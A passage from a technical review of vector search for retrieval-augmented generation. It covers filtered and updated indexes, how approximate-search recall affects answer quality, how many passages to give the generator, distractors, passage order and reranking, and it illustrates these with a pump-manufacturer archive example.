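Inverse distance ratio needs neither a judge nor a tolerance. At k = 100, Dimitropoulos found that HNSW needed on average 9.4 times as many distance computations to reach a recall of 0.95 as to reach a ratio of 0.95. But 0.95 doesn't mean the same quality on both scales. Loh and Lee describe a set of image vectors where, for 92% of queries, the 100 nearest neighbours were all within 1.1 times the distance of the nearest one. For those queries, a search could miss all ten nearest neighbours and still have an inverse ratio above 0.9.

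Dimitropoulos also tested how lower recall affects generated answers, using simulated results in which the next-nearest passages replaced the missed ones. These are the mildest possible misses, and they don't resemble those of a graph search that ends up in the wrong region.

For the pump archive, plain recall and Robustness-0.1@10 are enough for the sweep. The engineer can then count how many of the test questions' gold passages exact search finds but the index misses. This measures semantic recall using the human labels that already exist.

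### Metadata filters

Many systems filter searches by metadata, for example to return only documents that the user is allowed to read. A setting tuned without filters can fail badly once they are in use.

The simplest method, post-filtering, searches as usual and then discards passages that don't match the filter. If 1% of passages match and the filter is unrelated to the topic, an average of one in 100 candidates will remain, so getting ten results takes about 1,000 candidates. HNSW can instead apply the filter during the search and continue until the queue contains efSearch matching vectors. If a share s of the vectors matches, this takes about efSearch/s steps, or 10,000 for efSearch = 100 and s = 1%. ACORN-1, which Lucene, Weaviate, Qdrant and Vespa have adopted, saves time by considering only matching vectors within two links of the current one.

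Kim and Choe (2026), in *RACORN*, measured both graph methods on 100 million image vectors with k and efSearch at 100:

| Share of vectors that pass | HNSW recall | HNSW time | ACORN-1 recall | ACORN-1 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.951 | 39 ms | 0.669 | 6.0 ms |
| 1% | 0.970 | 101 ms | 0.403 | 5.8 ms |
| 0.5% | 0.977 | 185 ms | 0.171 | 6.0 ms |
| 0.1% | 0.989 | 755 ms | 0.005 | 0.1 ms |

ACORN-1 fails because its search stops, often with fewer than k results, when no vector within two links passes the filter. Raising efSearch to 1,600 didn't bring its recall above 0.53 at a share of 0.5%. Kim and Choe's remedy, RACORN-1, also searches through some vectors that fail the filter, without returning them. It reached a recall of at least 0.95 at all four shares, and at a share of 1% it was 1.3 to 8.4 times as fast as HNSW for a recall of 0.9.

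When few vectors pass the filter, a flat search over just those vectors is often better still. For the 100,000 image vectors in the table's last row, this would take about half a millisecond when scanning 100 GB a second. Kim and Choe found this method the fastest when fewer than about 0.5% of vectors pass, provided the system already has the list of passing vectors. *FAVOR* (2026), another method for filtered search, switches to exact search below 1%.

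Some databases switch to exact search automatically, but not always well. Amanbayev and colleagues report that Milvus kept its recall high under narrow filters because it can fall back on exact search, while pgvector's query planner often chose an approximate index even when an exact scan would have taken about as long. They also found that IVF could beat HNSW under narrow filters.

To measure recall with a filter, the engineer has to apply the filter first and then run exact search on the remaining passages. Logging how often a search returns fewer than k passages is also useful and requires no exact search.

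### Deletions

*Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) compared ways of deleting 80% of a million vectors from an HNSW index. Marking vectors as deleted without removing them gave the best recall, even better than rebuilding the graph, because every path stayed intact. But the marked vectors still took up memory, and by the end each search needed about three times as many distance computations as with the paper's repair method. Recall with the repair method was 5 to 10 percentage points lower than with marking. Recall fell fastest when vectors were removed without repairing the links.

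Yet *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) found that an index got markedly worse after 20% of its vectors were marked as deleted but not removed. How the software handles deleted vectors may explain the difference. If they take up places in the search queue and half the vectors near a query are deleted, an efSearch of 100 works like one of about 50. In that case, raising efSearch restores recall until the next rebuild.

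More search effort can't fix a graph that has lost links. In *MERIT*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) deleted half of the one million image vectors in an HNSW index. With an earlier repair method, the share of vectors that a search could reach fell from 99.2% to 91.7%, and recall was 0.890. With MERIT, 97.9% were reachable, and recall was 0.972.

Repairing the graph after a deletion is difficult because each vector stores its own links but no record of which vectors link to it. MERIT searches for the deleted vector to find most of the vectors that link to it. It then connects these vectors and the deleted vector's former neighbours with a minimum spanning tree (the shortest set of links that joins them all) and a few extra links. A version number makes searches ignore any old links the repair missed. A deletion takes about as long as an insertion.

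### Insertions and new kinds of questions

Insertions lower recall more gradually. Loh and Lee tuned indexes to a mean recall of 0.99 on half of a set of image vectors. They then repeated an update five times, each time adding 10% new vectors and deleting the oldest 10%. At k = 100, IVF fell short of 0.99 on 13.5% of queries before the updates and on 22.3% after them, while HNSW went from 11.1% to 16.7%. Even Quake, an index designed to adapt to changes and meet a recall target, went from 7.9% to 17.5%.

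The new vectors arrived cluster by cluster, which is harder for an index to handle than a random mixture. This is also realistic, since thousands of similar service notes may arrive within weeks if the manufacturer launches a new pump. In an IVF index, they would be concentrated in a few lists whose centroids come from older documents. Raising nprobe is the quickest fix, but retraining the centroids lasts longer. For graphs, *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* found that rebuilding part of the index after 20% growth clearly improved it.

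The questions can change while the documents stay the same. The manufacturer might open the system to customers in another country, or let a search agent write the queries in place of the technicians. Recall measured on the old sample would still be good, because the sample contains none of the new questions.

Both kinds of change require repeating the measurement on recent questions. The engineer must also rerun the exact search, because the saved neighbours may include deleted chunks and lack new ones, which would make the index's recall look lower than it is. For the pump archive, 2,000 questions from the past week take 13 minutes, so the check can run every night, with separate figures for each language and each common filter.

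## How much approximate search changes the answer

Four experiments measured how much accuracy answers lose when an approximate index misses neighbours, and the losses ranged from almost none to half.

Dimitropoulos lowered search recall to 0.4 with hardly any effect on the answers. Leto and colleagues lowered it to 0.7 and found a small loss in answer quality. In *Towards Robustness*, the loss depended on both the type of index and its recall. Quinn, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reported that a graph index reduced their system's accuracy by up to 53%.

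| Study | Generator | Passages searched | Source of the misses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitropoulos | Llama 3.1 8B | 3,358 to 78,675 | Simulated, k = 10 | Graded quality changed by less than 2% |
| Leto and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B | 21 million (ASQA), 112 million (Natural Questions) | Lower search effort in a graph index, k = 10 | Gold recall on ASQA fell from 0.387 to 0.361 |
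| *Towards Robustness* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.8 million | Four indexes at several settings, k = 10 | 76.7% correct with exact search, 74.9% with ScaNN at recall 0.90 |
| Quinn and colleagues | T5-base, Llama-3 8B and 70B | Wikipedia, 50 GB of vectors | HNSW in place of exact search, k = 1 or 16 | Accuracy fell by 23% to 53% at k = 1 |

Most of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in which neighbours the search missed, how unevenly the misses fell across the questions, and how many passages the generator received. These differences do not fully explain the size of the largest loss.

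### Which neighbours go missing

Leto and colleagues changed only the search effort of their graph index. They set it to search recalls of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, and compared the results with exact search over the same BGE-base embeddings:

| Search recall | Gold recall, ASQA | Gold recall, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (exact) | 0.387 | 0.278 |
| 0.95 | 0.377 | 0.274 |
| 0.9 | 0.363 | 0.264 |
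| 0.7 | 0.361 | 0.245 |

If the index had missed three of every ten neighbours at random, it would also have missed 30% of the gold passages that exact search finds, and gold recall on ASQA would have fallen from exact search's 0.387 to 0.271. Measured recall was 0.361, only 7% below exact search.

Some of the passages that replace the missed neighbours are also gold passages, which explains part of the difference. Exact search on ASQA has a gold recall of 0.387 at k = 10 and 0.490 at k = 20, so each rank from 11 to 20 adds about 0.01. Three such replacements would raise the estimate to 0.302.

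The rest could come from the ranks of the missed neighbours. Gold passages are more common near the top of the list, so a search that misses mainly the lower ranks loses fewer of them. The following estimates for a search recall of 0.7 use the gold recall that Leto and colleagues measured at different values of k:

| Assumption | ASQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random misses, no gold among the replacements | 0.271 | 0.195 |
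| Random misses, replacements from ranks 11 to 20 | 0.302 | 0.217 |
| Only ranks 8 to 10 missed, same replacements | 0.356 | 0.257 |
| Measured | 0.361 | 0.245 |

The measured values are much closer to the third row than to the first. They also make it unlikely that the index failed completely on many questions. If it had found nothing for 30% of the questions and everything for the rest, gold recall would again have been about 0.271, unless exact search also did badly on those questions.

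Approximation added little to what exact search already missed. On ASQA, the share of gold passages missed rose from 61.3% with exact search to 63.9% at a search recall of 0.7. About 96% of those misses therefore came from the embeddings, the way the text was divided and the limit of ten passages. The share is the same for Natural Questions.

Leto and colleagues found that correctness fell only slightly too. They also grouped the questions by how many gold passages were in the prompt. Correctness was much higher with one gold passage than with none, and the benefit of adding more levelled off once about half of them were present.

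### Citations suffer more than short answers

On Natural Questions, lower search effort reduced citation recall, the share of statements that their citations supported. With Mistral, citation recall was 55.9% with exact search, 55.3% at a search recall of 0.95, 52.4% at 0.9 and 49.9% at 0.7. The 95% intervals at 0.95 and 0.7 don't overlap. Llama-2 cited less reliably throughout, and its citation recall fell from 28.4% at 0.95 to 25.0% at 0.7.

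There was no such clear decline on ASQA. Mistral's citation recall was 57.6% at a search recall of 0.95 and 56.0% at 0.7, a difference within the margin of error. Leto and colleagues attribute this to ASQA having more gold passages per question, which makes losing one less important.

They also removed gold passages directly and filled the gaps with the nearest other passages. Reducing gold recall from 1.0 to 0.7 lowered Mistral's citation recall on Natural Questions from 75.0% to 66.7%, or about 0.3 points for every point of gold recall. Citation recall fell much more per point of gold recall when they lowered search effort instead. Between search recalls of 0.95 and 0.7, citation recall fell by 5.5 points and gold recall by only 2.9, a ratio of about 1.9 to 1.

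One possible reason is that the annotators marked only some of the passages that support an answer, so the index also missed supporting passages that gold recall doesn't count. Another is that each gold passage matters more when the prompt contains few of them. Either way, gold recall alone can understate how much a faster search weakens the support for answers.

Leto and colleagues conclude that gold recall affects answers more than search recall does. This holds in their two experiments, but the comparison is uneven because removing gold passages directly lowered gold recall by up to 50 points, whereas the approximate search lowered it by about three.

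### Two indexes with the same mean recall

The effect of an index also depends on how its misses fall across the questions. Suppose exact search with k = 10 supports the answers to 1,000 questions about the pump archive. Two approximate indexes both have a mean recall of 0.9, so each misses 1,000 of the 10,000 true neighbours:

- The even index misses one neighbour for every question.
- The uneven index finds no true neighbours for 50 questions (5%), misses one for another 500, and finds all ten for the other 450.

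The number of questions that lose their support depends on what the answers need. For simplicity, assume that the replacement passages never contain the evidence:

| Evidence needed | Questions lost, even index | Questions lost, uneven index |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three passages | 0 | 50 |
| One particular passage, which ranks tenth for 5% of questions; single misses always hit the tenth neighbour | 50 | 75 |
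| One particular passage; single misses hit every rank equally often | 100 | 100 |
| All of four passages; single misses hit every rank equally often | 400 | 250 |

If several manuals give the P-40's warranty period, the even index loses no questions, because a single miss still leaves two usable passages. The uneven index loses the 50 questions for which it finds nothing. When an answer depends on one passage and misses are random, both indexes lose 10% of the questions, so only mean recall matters.

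The ranking of the two indexes reverses for questions that need four passages. The even index damages 40% of them, because the one passage it misses per question has a four in ten chance of being needed. Half of the uneven index's misses fall on 50 questions that are already damaged after the first few misses, so the rest don't add to the number of damaged questions.

### Complete failures in a real test

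*Towards Robustness* tested question answering on 6,900 real questions from MS MARCO. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each question from ten passages. With exact search, GPT-4o-mini judged 76.7% of the answers correct.

The researchers then looked at a sample of questions by each question's search recall. At a recall of 0.4, accuracy was still more than 91% of its exact-search value. It fell to 70% of that value at a recall of 0.2 and 40% at 0.1. If every answer had depended on one particular passage and the misses had been random, these figures would have been about 40%, 20% and 10%. Many of the questions must therefore have had more than one usable passage, or answers that Gemini could give without retrieval.

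An uneven index does worse in this situation. ScaNN, which partitions the vectors, reached 74.9% accuracy at a mean recall of 0.90. DiskANN, a graph index, needed a mean recall of 0.96 to reach the same accuracy, and it processed 14,606 queries a second compared with ScaNN's 25,054.

Another comparison in the paper, at equal mean recall, gives ScaNN 75.8% and DiskANN 74.0%. Search recall was below 0.2 for 0.3% of questions with ScaNN and 2.6% with DiskANN. (The DiskANN graph had more links per point than in the test described earlier, which may be why fewer queries failed.) If the additional 2.3% of questions had all lost their answers, accuracy would have fallen by

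0.023 × 76.7 = 1.8 percentage points,

which is the whole gap between the two indexes. Some of those questions probably still got correct answers, so less severe misses must have contributed as well. But severe failures were clearly important, and the share of questions with a recall of at least 0.2 predicted accuracy better than mean recall did.

Fetching more candidates only partly solves the problem. On queries where HNSW had failed badly, it still missed the true nearest neighbour more than half the time when tested with 100 candidates instead of ten, at search efforts typical in practice. A reranker could not have recovered the neighbour in those cases.

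### Misses that are mild by design

Dimitropoulos's experiment has no complete failures because a program created the misses. To produce a search recall of 0.4, the program replaced six of each question's ten nearest passages with those ranked 11th to 16th. Every question therefore had the same recall, and the replacements were nearly as close to the question as the passages they replaced.

Llama 3.1 8B answered about 200 questions from each of three collections with human reference answers. As recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4, BERTScore varied by at most 1.2% and the grade assigned by a language model varied by less than 1%. Embedding similarity between the generated and reference answers varied by up to 5.1%, but not in a consistent direction. For HotpotQA, this similarity was higher at a recall of 0.6 than with exact search, so much of the variation is probably noise.

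For two other collections, which had no human answers, the same model wrote the reference answers from the exact search results. The scores therefore measure how much the wording or content changed, rather than correctness. Embedding similarity fell by 3.5% on one collection and 5.7% on the other, and the grades fell by at most 1.5%.

The paper doesn't specify which six passages the program removed. If it always kept the four nearest, the best evidence usually stayed in the prompt. If it removed six at random, a single gold passage would have disappeared about 60% of the time. In that case, nearly constant scores would suggest that the scoring is insensitive to lost evidence, or that the model could answer without it.

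The results show that mild search misses leave the general quality of an answer intact, but they don't show whether its key figure is still supported. None of the scores measured faithfulness. BERTScore barely changes when a number in the answer changes, and the average grades were all between 8.7 and 9.2 out of 10, which left little room for differences.

The collections were also small, so gold passages probably ranked higher and were less likely to be missed than in a large archive. The largest collection consisted of the 78,675 candidate passages that came with the dataset's questions, less than 1% of the number in the pump archive.

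### Why one study found much larger losses

Quinn and colleagues used questions from Natural Questions and Wikipedia passages of 100 words. They tested HNSW with two settings, ANNS-1 and ANNS-2, and reported these losses of accuracy compared with exact search:

| Generator | k = 1, ANNS-1 | k = 1, ANNS-2 | k = 16, ANNS-1 | k = 16, ANNS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, fine-tuned | 22.6% | 34.0% | 13.6% | 22% |
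| Llama-3 8B | 52.8% | 53.4% | 38.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 51.0% | 51.5% | 38.4% | 45.2% |

These are presumably relative losses, so that a fall from 40% to 20% correct would count as 50%.

The losses are larger at k = 1 than at k = 16 because, at k = 1, no second passage can make up for missing the nearest one. This also distinguishes the experiment from the other three, which gave the generator ten passages.

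But more search effort appears to give worse results. The paper sets efSearch to 2,048 for ANNS-1 and 10,000 for ANNS-2, yet ANNS-2 has the larger loss in every case. On the same graph, a higher efSearch should find at least as many true neighbours. The paper also contradicts itself, calling ANNS-2 the best of the approximate settings in one place and giving its efSearch as 2,048 in another. The list of losses may have the two labels swapped, but this is a guess.

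Swapping them would not explain the size of the losses. At k = 1, the generator's input changes only if the search returns a different passage. The Llama-3 8B system lost 52.8% of its accuracy, so it must have received a different passage for roughly half or more of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. HNSW normally misses far fewer passages. In *Towards Robustness*, its mean recall on MS MARCO was 0.70 to 0.95 with efSearch between 30 and 500.

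One possible cause is that the graph used Euclidean distance while the exact search used the inner product. Encoders of this type often produce vectors of different lengths, so the two searches would disagree even if the graph search were thorough. But Karpukhin and colleagues found that the two measures worked about equally well for their similar encoder, so a mismatch alone might not halve the accuracy. Alternatively, a graph built on inner products could have led searches towards long vectors that point in the wrong direction. Quinn and colleagues state neither the graph's distance measure nor its search recall, so these explanations are also guesses.

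The prompt may have increased the losses because it instructed the Llama models to answer only if they were "completely sure", so a missing passage could turn a correct answer into an abstention. The T5 model, which had learned to produce answers from question-passage pairs, had smaller losses.

The study aimed to justify hardware that speeds up exact search, and part of its argument holds even if the losses are overstated. Saving time on the search can make the whole system slower, because compensating for a poor search by retrieving more passages gives the generator more text to process. With T5 as the generator, ANNS-2 with 16 passages gave 3% higher accuracy and 128% higher throughput than ANNS-1 with 128 passages.

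### Answers from memory hide missing passages

*Towards Robustness* also tested agents that search several times, on 4,800 HotpotQA questions, which often need facts from more than one article. The agents searched 21 million Wikipedia passages with k = 5. With Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to use search, an IVF index at a mean recall of 0.80 or 0.85 (the paper gives both figures) matched HNSW at 0.90.

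In the worked example, the uneven index did better on questions that need several passages. That changes with an agent, which looks for one fact at a time, so each search may need to find only one passage. A search that finds nothing relevant can then stop the agent at that step. The agents often tried again after a failed search, but two thirds of these retries also returned nothing relevant.

A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could sometimes answer without the missing passage. Even with exact search, a judge found that 233 of its correct answers relied on the model's own knowledge. With HNSW at a mean recall of 0.91, that number rose to 258, while IVF at the same recall barely raised it.

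Accuracy, counting only correct answers that came from retrieved text, was 55.5% with exact search, 54.2% with IVF and 53.0% with HNSW. An ordinary correctness score would also count the 25 additional answers from memory, about 0.5% of the questions, so the measured loss for HNSW would have been about 2 points instead of 2.5.

These answers are correct but unsupported. The generator has probably never seen the pump manufacturer's contracts, so it is unlikely to answer questions about them from memory. A test on Wikipedia questions can therefore make an index look safer than it would be for a private archive.

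### The generators are out of date

None of these experiments used a generator that was current in December 2026. T5-base dates from 2019, Llama 2 from 2023, and the Llama 3 models and the version of Mistral tested from 2024. The most recent, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, came out by spring 2025, more than a year and a half earlier. Most of the others were small even for their time. *RAGMark* (2026), a newer framework for testing RAG systems, also used Llama models with only 1 to 8 billion parameters.

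The effect of search recall on gold recall doesn't depend on the generator, so the figures from Leto and colleagues still apply to their embedding model and passages. The effect on answers could be different today. A current model probably knows more public facts, so it would correctly answer more Wikipedia questions even when the search misses the relevant passage. It might also make better use of partial evidence, or abstain more reliably when the evidence is missing. But no generator can quote a contract clause that the search failed to return, so support is likely to change less than correctness.

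### Measuring the loss on the archive itself

Before measuring the loss from approximate search, an engineer should check whether the system needs it. Quinn and colleagues found that exact search on ordinary processors took up to 97% of the response time. *RAGMark* split an exact index of 9.2 million passages, nearly as many as in the pump archive, across two GPUs. A search took about 27 milliseconds at k = 5 and only slightly longer at k = 10, while Llama-3 8B needed about half a second to read ten passages and write an answer. Approximate search could hardly have made that system noticeably faster, although it might have reduced the memory or hardware needed.

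If an approximate index is necessary, its settings should be tested together with the other choices that affect answers, because these choices interact. RAG-Stack, a program by Zhang and colleagues that searches for good combinations of settings, groups the index type, nprobe and efSearch with chunk size and k as choices that can change the answer. It separates them from choices such as batching, which affect only speed. In the researchers' tests, raising k improved the answers with some chunk sizes and made them worse with others.

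*RAGPerf* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for running such comparisons with five common databases, including Milvus, Qdrant and Elasticsearch. It measures context recall, answer accuracy and factual consistency, along with speed and memory use. It can also add, change and delete documents during a test, which would show whether an index gets worse as the archive changes.

The basic experiment for the pump archive is to answer the same questions with exact search and with the tuned index, keeping the generator, prompt and k the same. RAG-Stack reuses an earlier quality score when the retrieved passages and all later settings are identical, and the same shortcut works here. With an index like DiskANN, which found all ten neighbours for 76.6% of queries in the earlier test, about 470 of 2,000 questions would need a second answer and a comparison of the evidence.

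The sample has to be large because the expected loss is small. In the earlier example with 300 questions, a net loss of 2 percentage points could have been due to chance. With 2,000 questions, the 95% interval around the same loss would be about ±0.9 points.

If the loss is too large, the engineer can choose what to try next by checking recall on the affected questions. If recall is near zero for most of them, the engineer can raise efSearch or test an IVF index, even if mean recall already looks high. If most have lost only one or two neighbours, the answers probably depend on passages that no other chunk can replace, and the index needs higher recall for every question.

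## Choosing how many passages to give the generator

The number of passages, k, often affects gold recall more than the index does. When Leto and colleagues lowered search recall from 1.0 to 0.7 on ASQA at k = 10, gold recall fell by 2.6 percentage points. Keeping exact search but halving k to 5 would have lowered it by 10.3 points.

Raising k can only improve support, because the longer list includes everything in the shorter one. But later passages are less likely to be gold, and many are distractors, which resemble the question but don't contain the answer. The generator then has to find the evidence in a longer prompt, which also takes more time and money to process.

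### More evidence, worse answers

The ASQA results with Mistral-7B and BGE-base embeddings show both effects (all figures in percent):

| k | Gold recall | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 30.7 | 52.3 | 63.7 |
| 5 | 28.4 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 59.0 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 58.5 | 53.9 |
| 20 | 49.0 | 38.1 | 53.8 | 47.4 |
| 100 | 69.2 | 32.8 | 25.9 | 24.0 |
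| Gold passages only | 100 | 50.7 | 65.2 | 62.3 |

Correctness peaks at k = 10, but the scores at 5, 10 and 20 are within the margin of error of each other. It falls to 32.8% at k = 100, a drop well outside that margin. Citation recall peaks at k = 5, so if users need to check answers against their citations, the best k is smaller than it would be for correctness alone. Of the five gold passages for each ASQA question, the average prompt contains about two at k = 10, along with eight other passages, and 3.5 at k = 100, along with 96.5 others.

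The best k also depends on the questions and the retriever. On Natural Questions, with the same generator and embeddings, correctness and citation recall both peaked at k = 20. With ColBERT, a multi-vector retriever, correctness peaked at k = 10 and citation recall at k = 2. ColBERT found more gold passages among its first few results, which may be why fewer passages were enough.

Giving the generator very few passages can be worse than giving it none. On Natural Questions, Mistral answered 46.7% correctly without passages and 37.9% with one passage retrieved by BGE. Gold recall at k = 1 was only 7.2%, so an unhelpful passage probably often caused the model to miss questions it could answer without retrieval.

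### Small generators reach their limit early

Muthyam varied k, the number of passages given to the generator, between 2 and 5. The share of prompts containing the answer rose from 69.9% to 79.6%, but the F1 score of the answers peaked at 0.540 with k = 3 and fell to 0.426 with k = 5. Truncation, rather than distractors, may have caused the drop. The generator, Flan-T5-base, read at most 512 tokens, and the average input at k = 5 was 470. Because the question came after the passages, truncating a long prompt could have removed the question.

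Bennani and Moslonka found that Ministral-8B's BERTScore was steady between 500 and 2,500 tokens of passages and 4% to 5% lower at 10,000. Exact match was highest at about 2,500 tokens, or eight of the pump archive's chunks. Abstentions fell from about 30% at 500 tokens to 11% at 10,000, which could mean the model found the evidence more often or guessed more often. In *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026), another small model's faithfulness fell beyond k = 10.

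### Larger models and questions that need several passages

Stronger generators can use much longer lists. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested three models on 50 questions that each need two to four facts from different news articles. They used exact rankings of 256-token chunks and asked the models to cite their evidence:

| k | Questions with all evidence retrieved | GPT-5 correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct | Gemini 3 Flash correct |
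|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 58% | 42% | 38% |
| 10 | 28% | 60% | 48% | 44% |
| 25 | 44% | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| 50 | 58% | 72% | 70% | 64% |
| 100 | 64% | 76% | 68% | 62% |
| 200 | 90% | 76% | 74% | 66% |

With only 50 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so small differences between rows mean little. But all three models did much better at k = 50 than at k = 4, and none got clearly worse at higher k, even with about 51,000 tokens of passages.

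Finding all the evidence is much harder than finding some of it. Across the benchmark's 2,255 answerable questions, the top ten chunks included at least one gold fact for 82% and every gold fact for only 19%. The models also answered many questions correctly without all the evidence, so those answers lacked full support.

Another score in the study is easier to pass when k is small. An answer passes if it is correct and cites every gold line in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to cite facts that the search missed. GPT-5 passed on 34% of questions at k = 4, but on only 20% to 26% at larger values. The prompt at k = 4 held all the evidence for only 14% of questions, so more than half of the passing answers had incomplete support.

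### Are distractors or length to blame?

Giving the generator more passages lengthens its input and also adds passages that compete with the one containing the answer. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, separated the two effects by keeping the length nearly constant. They gave two small models SQuAD questions, each with 20 snippets of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. In the harder version, the other 19 were the snippets that ranked highest in a keyword search for the question but didn't contain the answer. The easier version replaced 15 of those 19 with low-ranked snippets from the same collection.

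| Snippets in the prompt | Phi-2, exact match | Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| Gold, 4 close matches, 15 low-ranked | 30.5% | 26.5% |
| Gold, 19 close matches | 24.5% | 22.0% |

Replacing the close matches recovered 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost. Qwen recovered 4.5 of its 29.5 points, which is within the margin of error, though its F1 score clearly improved. Length doesn't necessarily explain the rest of the loss, because four close matches remained in the easier version. With 80-word snippets, Qwen's gain in exact match disappeared, perhaps because the extra context made it easier to tell the snippets apart.

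Other experiments disagree about how harmful distractors are. Leto and colleagues added a few non-gold passages to ASQA's gold ones. Correctness fell from 50.7% to 49.9% with passages from around the top ten and to 49.2% with passages ranked 95th to 100th, so the closer matches did no more harm. Citation recall fell by about six points in both cases. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) found much larger losses with Flan-T5-XL. One distractor lowered the score by more than 26% on questions that needed two passages, and by about 14% on those that needed three or four.

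The pump archive could be a difficult case because its warranty clauses differ mainly in model number and warranty period. So results from encyclopedia articles may understate how often a generator would pick the wrong clause.

### Does the order of passages matter?

Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that language models used information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. Li, Li and colleagues reported in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) that this could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 points.

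The effect of document position is much smaller in newer models. Li and colleagues put one gold document at five different positions among 20. On English questions, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. DeepSeek-V4's gap was larger in Arabic, at 6.2 points. Letting DeepSeek models reason at length before answering made accuracy more even across positions. However, the other 19 documents were random, so they were easier to rule out than close matches would be.

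Text that resembles the task can still cause large position effects. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a maths problem among 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of other text. When that text consisted of similar unanswered problems, four recent models scored 16 to 56 points lower with the task in the middle than at the end. When it consisted of solved problems, three of the four showed almost no difference. The test moved the question rather than the evidence, and when the surrounding problems are also unanswered, it may be unclear which one the model should solve. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the task at the end restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. RAG prompts should therefore put the user's question after the passages.

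The order of the passages probably matters less. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues, which found that position has only a marginal effect in practical RAG systems because distractors occupy the favourable positions too. With five passages, Iratni and colleagues measured an exact match of 55.7% with the relevant ones last, 54.5% with them first and 53.9% with them in the middle. Putting the best passages last is easy, but it is unlikely to make up for a poor selection.

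None of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Those models may handle long lists of passages better, but the engineer still has to test them on near matches from the archive.

### What a reranker can gain or lose

With a reranker, the search can fetch many candidates while the generator reads only a few. A cross-encoder reranker scores each candidate's relevance separately, while a list-wise reranker is a language model that reads all the candidates in one prompt and ranks them by relevance. Both compare the actual words, so they may detect a difference between "P-40" and "P-44" that the embeddings barely reflect. Reranking 50 pump chunks requires reading about 15,000 tokens per question.

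The improvement from reranking can be large. In *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026) searched 7,318 financial documents for 23,088 questions. Hybrid search placed the right document in the top five for 69.5% of questions, and reordering 50 candidates with a commercial reranker from Cohere raised this to 81.6%. The top-ten figure rose less, from 80.1% to 86.1%, so reranking helped most when the generator could receive only a few documents. Akarsu et al. did not measure whether the answers also improved.

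A weak reranker can also undo the work of a good embedding model. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, retrieved 20 chunks for each of 500 questions and passed on five:

| Order of the candidates | Answer chunk in the top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model alone | 89.0% | 62.8% |
| Cross-encoder (bge-reranker-base) | 76.8% | 54.0% |
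| List-wise reranker (GPT-4o-mini) | 96.0% | 65.6% |

The same two rerankers had tied on a standard web-search benchmark, where they reordered keyword results and each raised nDCG@10 from 49.1 to about 70.6. A reranker's benchmark score can therefore poorly predict how it will affect results from a different first search. Many of the chunks mixed unrelated topics, which made the cross-encoder's task harder, but the loss persisted for chunks mostly about one subject. The list-wise reranker's advantage over the embedding order in correct answers was within the margin of error. *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also found that reranking usually helped but sometimes did worse than retrieval alone.

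The best number of candidates to rerank is less clear. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that matches social-media claims to scientific papers, which worked about equally well with 20 to 100 candidates and slightly better with 50. Akarsu and colleagues report a recall of only 0.458 with 20 candidates, against 0.826 with 50 and 0.888 with 100. They attribute the low recall to right documents missing from the 20 candidates, but in their own results hybrid search ranked the right document in its top 20 for 87.7% of questions, so the low recall may have another cause. Fifty candidates is a reasonable starting point.

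Reranking can also take longer than the search. For 20 candidates in Zahweh and colleagues' test, the cross-encoder took 3.7 seconds on a laptop processor, and the call to GPT-4o-mini took 1.6 seconds. Even exact search of the pump archive takes only 0.4 seconds. A GPU would speed up the cross-encoder considerably.

### Letting k vary with the question

A fixed k gives a simple question as many passages as a complicated one. One alternative is to cut the list where the reranker's scores drop sharply. Zahweh and colleagues rescale the scores so that the best candidate has 1 and the worst 0, then compute the relative drop after each candidate i,

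δᵢ = 1 − sᵢ₊₁ / sᵢ.

The program stops at the first drop in score larger than a threshold θ, but always keeps between two and ten passages. Each drop is measured as a fraction of the previous score, so if the first four scores are 1.00, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.40, the drops are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.56. The program then keeps three passages if θ = 0.1 and continues past the fourth if θ = 0.7.

The original threshold of 0.7 rarely had an effect, and 84 of 97 test queries received ten passages. Lowering it to 0.1 improved the selection on the web-search benchmark, where the F1 score for the passages kept was 0.638, 0.070 higher than with the comparable fixed k. But the answers in the PDF test didn't improve. The lower threshold kept 5.4 chunks on average and gave 52.4% correct answers, against 54.0% for a fixed five chunks. The higher threshold kept 8.8 chunks and gave 57.8%, so this generator benefited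 from more text rather than from a better cutoff.

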